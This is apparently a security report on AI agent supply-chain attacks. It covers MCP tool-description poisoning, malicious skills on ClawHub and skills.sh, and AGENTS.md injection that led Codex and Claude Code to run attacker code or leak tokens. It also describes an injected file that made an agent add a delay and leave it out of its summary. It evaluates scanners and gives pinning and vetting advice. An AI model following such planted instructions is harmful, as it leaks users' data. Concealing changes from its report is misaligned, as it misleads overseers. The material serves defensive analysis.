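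5. The harness runs the call, because the agent has permission to use that tool. The key is now in the context, and a later call can send it out.

The log contains a permitted call to a trusted server and no call to the attacker's tool. To find the cause, an investigator would need the tool descriptions that were in the context at that step. Blocking calls to the attacker's server wouldn't stop the attack, because the tool's description has already influenced the agent by then.

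Other poisoned descriptions change an argument in a tool call. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to send an email, and a rule in an unrelated tool's description leads the model to replace the recipient's address with the attacker's. This is harder to notice than an extra call because the agent still calls the tool the user expected.

Wang and colleagues found that an effective malicious tool description states when to act, what to do and why the action is supposedly necessary. Hostile instructions borrowed from tests of other kinds of prompt injection almost never worked in a tool description. They contained only the action, without specifying when the model should take it.

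### How many servers carry poisoned descriptions

The most quoted figures come from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports studying 1,899 open-source servers and finding general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* points out that the general scan covered only 583 of these servers, and the scan for tool poisoning a random sample of 83. The tool-poisoning figure therefore rests on four or five servers, and the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2% and 13%.

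Kraishan's much larger scan found no poisoned descriptions in 14,353 servers and put the upper limit on the poisoning rate at 0.027%. This does not clearly refute the smaller study. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and using that number as the base raises the limit to about 0.09%. It also looked for known patterns of wording, so it could miss instructions phrased or hidden differently. The two studies used different scanners and collections of servers, more than a year apart. Obvious poisoning appears to be rare in the official registry, but nobody has a good estimate of how common subtle poisoning is.

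Counts of ordinary vulnerabilities need similar care. Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's warnings by hand and found that only seven of 42 command-injection warnings were correct. Correcting for this reduced the estimated share of affected servers from 1.06% to 0.18%. A search of the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 returned 116 entries, but *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 35 concerned open-source MCP servers.

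A company can't rely on popularity when choosing a server. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a project's GitHub stars and the number of warnings about it.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested 20 model settings against poisoned tools built around 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. The current version of their paper gives 1,348 test cases, though Huang and colleagues cite 1,312. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The highest success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. More capable models were often easier to mislead, which the researchers attribute to their better ability to follow instructions.

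The test counted an attack as successful only if the model made the harmful call to a trusted tool. Calls to the poisoned tool itself didn't count, although they might serve an attacker equally well. The tested models are also old now, so the 72.8% figure isn't a reliable estimate for current agents.

The newest broad test, *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026), covered all 9,720 combinations of 12 set-ups (11 agent frameworks and OpenAI's interface used directly), 18 models and 45 attacks. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Shaikh and Montaruli, who work for the software vendor Dynatrace, ran the tool calls and planted a secret to see whether it would leave the system.

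Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The overall figure combines outcomes of different seriousness. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's address in 255 cases, or 2.8% of the completed tests, and in another 487 the system contacted that address without sending the secret. The rest were mostly calls to tools on the attacker's server, which only recorded them. In a real attack, that server would have received whatever the calls contained.

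Newer models were not always safer. Anthropic's newest models did far better than their predecessors, but Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Recognising an attack also didn't always stop a model from following it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly identified the prompt injection and then followed it.

The low rates may also understate how vulnerable the best models are. All 45 attacks were based on published techniques, which may have been in the models' training data, and nobody adapted them to a particular model. MCP-ITP, a program that generates poisoned descriptions automatically, reached a success rate of 84.2% in earlier tests, though those tests used other models.

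Better models also can't fix every weakness in how tools enter the context. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, which lets web pages offer tools to agents. Attacks that exploited tool registration succeeded almost every time against both older and newer models. Success rates varied by model for attacks that depended on the wording of a tool's description, and one attack's rate fell from 74% to 59% between generations.

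### Whether the client or the model matters more

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested seven clients with four poisoned tools, including the supposed calculator that collects credentials. Only Cline and Gemini CLI checked tool descriptions, and both did so only partly.

| What the poisoned description tried to do | Clients that were safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy secret files into an argument | 3 | 3 | 1 |
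| Record the user's requests and tool calls | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Show a link that conceals its destination | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Download and run a script | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Cursor, a code editor, was unsafe in all four tests. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the third test because they run in a text terminal, which couldn't display such a link, so passing doesn't show that they can detect the attack. The fourth test is also weaker evidence about poisoning than it appears, since Cursor and Cline ran the script when someone explicitly told them to.

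Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude nearly the opposite, since nine of their 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli have stronger evidence on this point because they ran every model through nearly every framework. Huang and colleagues used different models in some clients, and they attribute several of the safe results to the model's refusal. But Huang and colleagues tested finished clients, which can add warnings and approval screens, while Shaikh and Montaruli tested frameworks, which are toolkits for developers.

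The frameworks that differed mostly did so by accident. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the 45 attacks. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the models produced. smolagents had the highest, 34.4%, which Shaikh and Montaruli attribute to its presenting tools to the model as code.

No framework deliberately checked tool descriptions, and few maintainers thought theirs should. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass descriptions on unchanged. The maintainers of the MCP development kit pointed to the host's review of tool calls, and Microsoft cited documentation that tells users of its AutoGen framework to treat servers as trusted. Each position is defensible on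 its own, but together they leave the checking to the company that builds the agent.

### Two of these attacks on the support agent

The mail server could be used for the same attack as postmark-mcp. Suppose its maker, or someone with access to the maker's publishing account, releases a version that sends a hidden copy of every reply to an outside address. The harness's machine installs it at the nightly restart. If each of the next day's 500 emails gets one reply, the attacker receives 500 messages with customers' names and order details. The agent behaves normally, and the log doesn't show the extra recipient because the server adds it after receiving the harness's call. The company could find the extra recipient by comparing the log with its email provider's record of recipients.

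The second attack comes through the framework's packages. The company installs the newest versions of these at each monthly build. A hijacked package would run inside the harness and could read any keys it had access to. If these included the refund tool's key, the attacker could bypass the daily limit in the tool's code.

Suppose each malicious release stays online for eight hours, like the Cline release, and appears at a random time. The nightly restart then falls within those hours with a probability of 8/24, or one in three. For a build every 30 days, the probability is 8/720, or one in 90. But the bad mail server would run for one day before the next restart replaced it, and the bad package for 30 days. The average exposure per malicious release is therefore the same:

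1/3 × 1 day = 1/90 × 30 days = 1/3 of a day.

Building less often makes infections rarer, but each one lasts longer unless someone notices it and rebuilds early. A stolen key keeps working even after a clean build, until the company replaces it.

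## Attacks through skills and instruction files

The support agent's PDF skill is part text and part program. An attacker who controls it can mislead the model, run code on the harness's machine, or split the attack between the text and the program so that neither looks dangerous by itself.

### How an agent finds, installs and loads a skill

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents, according to *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious-skill detection. Many developers get skills from public marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves users of OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which is run by the cloud company Vercel and lists skills from public code repositories. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to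 The Hacker News.

Akamai, an internet security company, explains that the harness first loads only a skill's description into the context, then loads the rest when a task needs it. The skill's instructions may then send the agent to further files. Loading a skill in stages saves space in the context, but it means that the model chooses a skill by its description. Badhe and Tiwari list ways to exploit this, such as stuffing a description with keywords, inventing endorsements or publishing many near-identical skills.

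Unlike an ordinary package, a skill can do harm through its text alone, because the agent carries out the skill's instructions with its own permissions. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, notes that a malicious skill can therefore act through the agent's logged-in sessions without exploiting a bug.

Sometimes the harm is visible only when a skill's prose and script are read together. The security firm Trail of Bits built such a skill for *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026). Its script changes the address from which a developer's machine downloads packages, and its prose describes the new address as the company's internal mirror. Many companies use such mirrors, so the script would be normal if the description were true. But the address belongs to an attacker, who could then supply any package the developer installs.

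Legitimate skills can also look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for Office documents contain a script that loads extra code into another program, probably to get around a restriction in Anthropic's own sandbox. A reviewer who rejected every skill that used a suspicious technique would reject these too.

### Four ways to attack through a skill

| Route | How it works | What a reader of the folder would find |
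|---|---|---|
| False prerequisite | The skill claims to need another program, and the user or the agent installs it | A download link or an installation command |
| Instructions to the agent | The text leads the model to misuse tools it already has | A sentence that looks like part of the procedure |
| Harmful script | The skill does its job and also runs the attacker's code | The code, unless it is in a compiled or hidden file |
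| Changed outside content | The text sends the agent to a web page, whose owner later changes it | An ordinary link |

False prerequisites are the most common route in known attacks, accounting for 86.3% of the 703 malicious skills from real marketplaces in *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing detectors. Typically, the documentation says that the skill won't work without a helper program. It tells Windows users to download the program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan, and Mac users to paste a command that fetches a password-stealing program. The attack can succeed without the model doing anything, because a person may follow the instructions.

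Harmful scripts are harder to notice when the skill also works. The security vendor Koi (2026) found two skills that searched a prediction market as promised, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the user's computer whenever a search ran. Trail of Bits instead hid its code in a compiled Python file that collected the machine's settings, and left the readable source beside it clean.

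Trail of Bits wrote a SKILL.md that directed the agent to a Word document for its real instructions. The agent followed them and ran a script hidden in the same document.

### Counting malicious skills on ClawHub

Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported at the start of February 2026 that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, ClawHavoc, which used false prerequisites. Other counts followed. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious open-source software, counted skills that shared the campaign's control server. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports a count by the Chinese security vendor Antiy, Unit 42 cites one by Bitdefender, and Ou and colleagues cite one by Cisco.

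| Who counted | When | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February 2026 | 341 skills | 11.9% of 2,857 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Skills published from 27 January to 2 February | 28 skills, then 386 more | None given |
| Bitdefender | Early February | None given | About 17% of the skills it analysed |
| Antiy | By 5 February | 1,184 packages from 12 accounts | None given |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 skills | About 7.7% of more than 10,700 |
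| Cisco | March | More than 800 skills | "Roughly 20%" |

Some of these differences are easy to explain. ClawHub nearly quadrupled in size between Koi's two counts, so the share of malicious skills fell even though their number more than doubled. Antiy counted packages, which may include several uploads of one skill. Cisco's percentage looks wrong, because 800 skills would be 20% of a registry of about 4,000, and ClawHub had already passed 10,700 in mid-February. Someone may have divided a later count by an earlier total.

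The shares also depend heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads. A single account published 677 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*. One person with an upload program could therefore take a marketplace from almost no malicious skills to more than 10% within days. These counts don't measure how many people installed the skills.

### Larger samples

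Academic studies of several registries found much lower shares:

| Study | Sample | Method | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) | 98,380 skills | Automated screening, then confirmation of the skills' behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000 skills from seven registries | A detector flagged 620 skills, which the researchers reviewed by hand | 400 (about 0.27%) |

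Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers confirmed attacks only among skills their software had flagged. But missed attacks are unlikely to explain a gap this large. ClawHub was a new marketplace under attack from one large campaign, whereas the academic samples contain many skills from places the campaign never reached.

A registry's own checks can be unreliable even if only a small share of its skills are malicious. Of the 400 malicious skills in *MalSkills*, 262 were in three registries that claim to screen for them, including ClawHub and skills.sh.

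*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports that about 80% of malicious skills had at least three separate security problems, and the most common number was four. A reviewer who finds one problem in a skill should therefore look for others.

Vulnerable skills are far more common than malicious ones. Badhe and Tiwari cite an audit that found serious security defects in up to a quarter of published skills. A defect may be an honest mistake, such as a script that accepts unsafe input, so these skills should be counted separately from malicious ones. The support agent's team has to consider both kinds, because a customer could exploit a vulnerable PDF script by sending a specially crafted attachment.

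### AIR's skill with a changeable link

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that an attacker can change what a skill does without changing its files. AIR published a skill that interviews users about their brand and designs a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and found no malicious line. The attack has four steps:

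1. The skill tells the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as authoritative, install the software it needs and not bother the user with the details.
2. A list of references gives the documentation's address, which belongs to AIR and not to Google.
3. Scanners examine the skill and mark it as safe.
4. AIR changes the page behind the link, and agents that use the skill follow the new instructions.

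Hoppe points out that a careful author might write the same instructions for any new tool. Only the address is wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR advertised the skill on Instagram and says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The payload only collected the user's email address. The Hacker News (2026) cautions that the figures for scale come only from AIR, which sells security products. Hoppe could check other parts of the story on GitHub, including the review that let the skill into a popular collection. The file was still there in September.

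According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, AIR later found 925 live skills that relied on web addresses that nobody owned any more, registered those addresses and gained control of about 134,000 agents. Sequoia invests in AIR, so these figures also need independent confirmation. Still, vetting a skill's author can't remove this risk, because an honest author may let a web address expire, and a stranger who buys it can then instruct every agent that uses the skill.

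### The skills.sh campaign

In July 2026, a real attacker changed the skill files themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs a campaign against users of Paperclip, an AI tool. On 2 July, the attacker copied Paperclip's public repository under a similar organisation name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 locations for passwords and keys.

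The main skill files continued to describe ordinary tasks. The agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install Paperclip, and other skills in the family referred to that document. A reviewer who read only one SKILL.md file could therefore have found nothing wrong.

Zenity discovered the campaign late on 1 August, and Vercel and GitHub removed the material within 12 hours of its report. The skills had been harmful for 22 days. The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, Python's main package registry, and researchers spotted one in less than two hours and the other within an hour. We can't conclude from one campaign that package registries are always faster, but they have had many more years to organise this kind of monitoring.

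By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. This total adds up the counters of many related skills, so one person who installed six of them would count at least six times. It also includes installs from before 11 July. Install counts can also be inflated. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises research by the security vendor Orca Security, which found a skills marketplace where an attacker could do this without logging in. Zenity doesn't know how many victims there were.

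Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that anyone who installed one of the malicious skills still has to delete it by hand.

### Whether static files protect skills

According to Help Net Security, Noma Security argues that skills resist rug pulls because they are usually static files that someone has to update by hand. Many tool servers instead fetch their newest version whenever the agent loads them.

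AIR's demonstration is a clear counterexample, because the skill's files stayed the same while the page they linked to changed. The Zenity case partly supports Noma. A developer who copied a Paperclip skill on 5 July and never updated it would have kept the harmless version. But if someone approved the skill on 5 July and colleagues installed it a week later, they would have received a different text from the one approved.

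Changes can also go unread when users update skills by hand. Orca found that the marketplace it studied updated skills in bulk, without reviewing each one separately or letting users pin versions. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) adds that users saw no list of changes. Orca built a skill that passed the marketplace's security audit, then used this update process to make it harmful.

Noma's argument therefore holds only if the company keeps its own copy of the skill, doesn't update it automatically, and has every instruction and program inside the folder. It doesn't hold for the PDF skill, which updates automatically.

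### Instruction files in folders and repositories

Besides skills, coding agents follow instructions in text files such as AGENTS.md, which tells them how to work on a project, for example which tests to run. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. Agents treat these files as trusted context, according to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, so anyone who can put such a file in the right folder may be able to direct the agent.

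In October 2026, the security vendor Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the file looked like dull engineering guidelines but led OpenAI's Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious npm package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

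Forever blocked the package on the customer's machine and then repeated the attack in its own tests. Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package. Claude Code resisted that attack, so the researchers wrote a different file, which presented an outside server as a company's internal gateway. In about half of the tests, Claude Code sent its requests and the user's login token to that server.

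Nobody knows how the original file reached the customer. Forever says a website could have saved it to the Downloads folder without asking, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer used a harmless file to confirm that websites can do this. The attack also requires someone to start an agent in that folder. About half of Forever's customers do so at least sometimes, though a vendor's customers may not be typical.

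The researchers are too generous in saying that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. The researchers reason that an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended, but a harness could refuse to read instruction files from Downloads, or ask the user before the agent changes its own settings. Claude Code normally does ask about the change in Forever's attack.

A compromised package can also write the instruction file. NVIDIA's researchers built a code library that detected when it was running inside Codex and created an AGENTS.md. The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program it was working on and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this adds little risk, since a malicious library can already run code. That is true on the machine where the library runs, but the instruction file also gets the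 agent to put the attacker's change into the project's source code, from which it could spread to every user of the program.

Forever advises users to read any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md they didn't write. This will catch crude attacks, but people aren't very good at spotting malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) covers an experiment with 500 README files, the documents that explain how to set up a project. Researchers added a step that sent private files to an outside server. When they worded it as a direct command, agents carried it out about 84% of the time. Fifteen people each read three of the documents and flagged anything unusual, and none identified the malicious step.

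Even a perfect review of a repository's files would miss some attacks. In a demonstration by Mozilla's security researchers, described in Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026), a repository's setup instructions lead the agent to run a command that fetches harmful code from an internet address record, so the code is never in the repository.

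The support agent's framework might read instruction files even though the agent isn't a coding agent. The team should check whether it does and where the harness saves attachments, because a customer can name an attachment AGENTS.md.

### An attack through the PDF skill

In mid-February, Koi found new categories of malicious skill on ClawHub, including PDF tools. The support agent's skill comes from a different developer and has worked well for months. Suppose someone steals the developer's publishing password and releases a new version with two changes. The instructions now say that the script reads scanned documents more accurately if it also receives the customer's order record. The script now sends scans to an online text-recognition service that the attacker runs.

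The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The harness installs the new version automatically.
2. A customer emails a scanned receipt (flows 1 and 3), and the harness loads the skill's instructions into the context (flow 5).
3. The model follows them and looks up the customer's order (flows 6, 7 and 8).
4. The record enters the context, and the model passes it to the script with the attachment (flows 5 and 6).
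5. The script uploads both to the attacker.

Legitimate skills ask for extra context, and legitimate programs use online text recognition, so someone who reviewed only the instructions or only the script could reasonably approve the change they saw. Limiting lookups to the sender's own orders wouldn't help, because the model looks up only the customer it is serving.

If one email in ten has a scanned PDF attached, the attacker receives 50 customers' records a day. Over 22 days, the length of time the Paperclip skills stayed harmful, that would be 1,100 records. The harness's log would show a normal lookup and a normal run of the script. If the harness also logs the hash of every skill it loads, the team could see that the skill had changed, but not why. The upload would appear only in a record of the machine's network connections, and the team's data-flow diagram has no arrow for it.

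The script could also search the harness's machine for stored keys without the model's help, as the Paperclip program did. A false prerequisite is less likely to work here because the model has no tool for installing software, but an employee might follow the instructions. The model can't open web pages either, so a changed link would matter only if the script fetched the page.

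## Vetting, pinning and isolating third-party components

The component table shows who could change each part of the support agent. The team can decide what to do about each part by asking five questions in order.

| Question | How to check | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent need it? | Remove it and see which tasks fail | Nothing, but a component that is gone can't be attacked |
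| Who supplies it? | Start from the supplier's own website, and verify signatures and attestations | The expected publisher or build system released these files |
| What does it contain? | Read it, scan it and run it in a sandbox | These checks found no problem in this version |
| Can it change? | Pin its version, hash and tool descriptions | The agent runs what the team approved |
| What can it reach if it turns hostile? | Restrict its files, network access and credentials | The damage stays within those limits |

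The first question can save the most work. For example, the support agent uses its PDF skill only to extract text from attachments, but the skill also puts a stranger's instructions into the context. The company could keep the script and replace those instructions with a few sentences of its own. Replacing the script too might make things worse, because a PDF reader that one employee writes in a week will probably have more bugs than a widely used one.

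### Signatures and attestations

A publisher can sign a component with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. As with agent cards, a signature doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy, and anyone who steals the key can sign too. Many skills have no signature to check. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks a skill goes through before it appears on ClawHub. At that time, signing was only a proposal.

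A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how a component was built, and from what source. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades this evidence. Its current version has three build levels above level zero, while older descriptions list four.

| Build level | Requirement | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher provides a record of the build | Honest mix-ups, though a dishonest publisher can invent the record |
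| 2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the record | Passing off a package built elsewhere as the project's own |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing each other and protects the signing keys from the project's build steps | Tampering through another build on the same service |

In May 2026, an attacker published malicious packages with valid attestations. The target was TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, describes three steps:

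1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. An automated process ran the attacker's code inside the real project.
2. That code planted files in a cache, a store of reusable build files, from which TanStack's release process later loaded them.
3. When the release process ran, the planted code copied an identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages on npm.

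CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published within about six minutes. The malicious versions stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys developers use to log in to other machines. Their attestations named the correct repository and release process. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the attacker hadn't modified the publishing process, so reading the definition of that process would not have revealed the attack.

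The attestations were accurate about where the packages came from, but they did not show that everything entering the build was clean. A service that fully met level 3 should have blocked the second step, because that level forbids one build from poisoning another's cache. No build level would help against a dishonest maintainer, such as the developer of postmark-mcp, who can put harmful code in the source and build it properly.

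Attestations are still worth checking. If a project's releases normally have one, an installer that requires it can reject a release that someone publishes from another computer with a stolen token.

### What static scanning misses

Scanners work in three main ways. Static rules search a component's files for suspicious patterns without running them. Model-based review uses a language model to check whether the component's behaviour fits its stated purpose. A sandbox test runs the component on an isolated machine, usually with fake credentials, and records the files it opens and the addresses it contacts.

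*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a static scanner on 2,000 ordinary skills and 266 malicious ones that the researchers had made themselves. The scanner caught 62% of the malicious skills overall and 93% of those that send data out, partly because reading a password, encoding it and sending it away leaves a recognisable chain in the code.

The scanner caught none of the 11 skills that damaged the user's computer, for example by deleting files, because legitimate clean-up scripts use the same commands. It caught five of 12 prompt injections, and those five also contained blocks of code. These groups are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but any scanner that relies on code patterns would have the same problems.

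Chen and colleagues also scanned the main instruction files of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414. The highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking code because of what they do.

Bhardwaj reports much better results for SkillFortify, another static tool. It detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. But a program generated all 540 skills and gave the harmless ones no suspicious behaviour. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test.

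SkillFortify also missed four of eight look-alike names and all eight cases of dependency confusion, in which an attacker's public package has the same name as a company's internal one. Finding these requires a list of genuine packages, which the tool doesn't have. Scanning would therefore not make up for skipping the question about the supplier.

Bhardwaj also offers a mathematical proof that a skill that SkillFortify reports as safe cannot exceed its declared permissions. The proof covers only operations that the tool can recognise in the files, so it doesn't cover a command that a script assembles while running.

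### What a sandbox test shows

*MalSkillBench* generated 3,757 malicious skills, ran each in a sandbox with a real coding agent, and kept the 3,214 whose attacks worked. Attacks in code left evidence such as opened files and network connections, but attacks made only of text left no such traces, so a language model judged whether the agent had followed them.

The result of a sandbox test also depends on the model that runs the skill. When Chen and colleagues ran their malicious skills with a planted credential, it leaked in one of 150 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 12 of 236 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Not every skill was designed to steal credentials, and the two models didn't receive the same set. Still, a tester who checked only whether the credential leaked would have approved nearly all of these malicious skills, and an agent whose model was more likely to follow malicious instructions might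 then have installed them.

An attacker can also write code that waits for a certain date or behaves normally when it detects a sandbox. A clean test run shows only that no visible attack happened under those conditions.

### How far scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and similar services. The second scanner uses static rules. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, relies partly on a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions.

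At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. Any two scanners shared at most 10.4% of their combined flags, only slightly more than chance would produce.

The scanners disagree largely because they look for different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's own review labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 it labelled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%. One suspicious skill was a genuine remote control for Roku televisions, from a known maintainer, that also accepted commands through channels it didn't properly disclose.

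A language model produced ClawHub's labels after seeing the scanners' results, so the labels don't establish which scanner was right, but the finding that the scanners disagree doesn't depend on them. Some of the researchers work for NVIDIA.

*MalSkillBench* provides a firmer test, with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The table shows six of the 12 scanner settings.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
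|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, model mode | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, static mode | Rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Sentry scored 97.6% on prompt injection in the paper's results, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on these attacks. Other scanners did have this weakness. For example, AI-Infra-Guard's rate fell from 99.2% for attacks in code to 74.8% for prompt injection.

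Results also depend on which malicious skills a test includes. VirusTotal's detection rate rose from 21.6% to 87.9% on the 703 skills from real marketplaces, because most of them delivered malware that antivirus engines recognise. It caught only 9.1% of the real skills that stole credentials directly. A company that chose a scanner by its record against past attacks could therefore be poorly prepared for other kinds of attack.

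Combining scanners doesn't remove the trade-off. Requiring three tools to agree reduced false alarms to between 1.2% and 1.6% of harmless skills, but detection fell to about 36%.

The scanner in *MalSkills* uses rules to find sensitive operations, links them across a skill's files and has a language model judge the result. It detected 92 of 100 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 100 harmless ones. Results varied widely by model. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the scanner detected 95 malicious skills but flagged 24 harmless ones, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it detected 70 and flagged 14.

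Companies that don't want to send their files to an outside model can scan skills with a small local one. Ou and colleagues built such a scanner, which takes about 27 seconds per skill on *MalSkillBench*. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.905 on that benchmark and 0.807 on a collection of confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces.

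### How many alarms are false

A scanner's error rates mean little without the share of malicious skills among those it scans. Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills and 0.3% are malicious, the share in ClawHub's review. This leaves 30 malicious skills and 9,970 harmless ones. If p is the malicious share, r the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms on harmless skills, the share of alarms that are real is

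pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The table applies the benchmark rates of three scanners.

| Scanner | Bad skills caught | Bad skills that pass | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 29.5 | 0.5 | 2,335 | 1% |
| *MalSkills* | 27.6 | 2.4 | 499 | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 6.5 | 23.5 | 10 | 39% |

About 19 of every 20 alarms from the *MalSkills* scanner would be false, even though it flags only 5% of harmless skills. Reviewing all the alarms at ten minutes each would take 88 hours.

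Its false-alarm rate was much lower in a real scan than on the benchmark. Of 150,108 skills, it flagged 220 that the researchers couldn't confirm as malicious, or about 0.15%. At that rate, the company would get 15 false alarms, and about two-thirds of all alarms would be real. The rates may differ because the benchmark's harmless skills were popular ones from ClawHub, which may do more risky-looking things than the average skill. The real scan doesn't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

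If a scanner with the *MalSkills* benchmark rates passed a skill, the chance that the skill is malicious would fall from one in 333 to about one in 4,000. This assumes the attacker didn't prepare for the scanner, but an attacker can run a public scanner before publishing and keep editing the skill until it passes.

### Pinning packages, servers and descriptions

Vetting a component is of little use if the build later installs a different version. Pinning to an exact version stops ordinary updates, and pinning to a hash also catches a file that someone has replaced without changing its version number. The lock file needs a hash for every package, including those installed as dependencies of other packages. The support agent's build currently pins only the framework.

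Tool descriptions need their own pins because a remote server can change them without releasing a new version. When a reviewer approves a tool, the harness hashes its name, description, schema and annotations. The harness recomputes the hash each time the server sends its tool list. If the hash has changed, the harness keeps the tool out of the context until someone has reviewed the change. Bhardwaj mentions MCPShield, an existing tool that uses hashes in a lock file to detect changes to tool servers' configurations.

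A server's behaviour can change while its description stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. If the server runs on the team's own machine, the team can also pin its code, but it can't pin code on someone else's machine. A skill's hash doesn't cover the web pages that the agent reads when it follows the skill.

A private mirror is the company's own store of approved components. If the build and start-up scripts download only from there, a change in the public registry can't reach the agent until an employee copies it over. The agent must not be able to change the mirror's address, since an attacker could otherwise direct it to a false mirror.

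### Waiting before an update

If the mirror has a waiting period, it accepts a release only after the release has been public for some time, so others may find a problem first. CIRCL's record of the TanStack attack appeared less than five hours after the first malicious version. A company that waited a day and then checked for warnings would have avoided the attack.

The malicious Cline release and the Paperclip attacker's two Python packages were discovered within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them too. It would not have avoided the Paperclip skills, which stayed harmful for 22 days. These are only a few cases, and undiscovered attacks may last much longer.

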